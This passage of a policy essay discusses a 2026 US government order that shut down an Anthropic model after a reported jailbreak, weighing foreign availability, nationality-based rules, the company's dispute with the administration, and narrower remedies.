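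Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that they found the same vulnerabilities and that every one could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the company is right, the order failed a simple test of foreign availability, because a Chinese model offered the same help throughout the 18 days.

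The government could answer that it was worried about the next jailbreak, which might have released abilities that no other model had. That is a fair reason to demand better safeguards quickly, but a weaker one for a rule based on nationality, because the Chinese group had used ordinary commercial accounts and a spy willing to lie about a hacking job would presumably lie about nationality too. Only the complete shutdown kept Fable from foreign spies, and it also cut off American hospitals.

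The dispute between Anthropic and the administration makes the motive for the June order harder to judge. Earlier in 2026, the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This does not show that the security concern was invented, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to answer.

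The department could have issued a narrower order that left Fable online for most purposes while Anthropic blocked the reported technique, or one that exempted allied security agencies from the start. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a standard process and of proportionate remedies. By 26 June the department had shown it could draw up a list of trusted users. When it lifted the controls four days later, Anthropic was still working with officials to extend Mythos to more of its partners, including those abroad.
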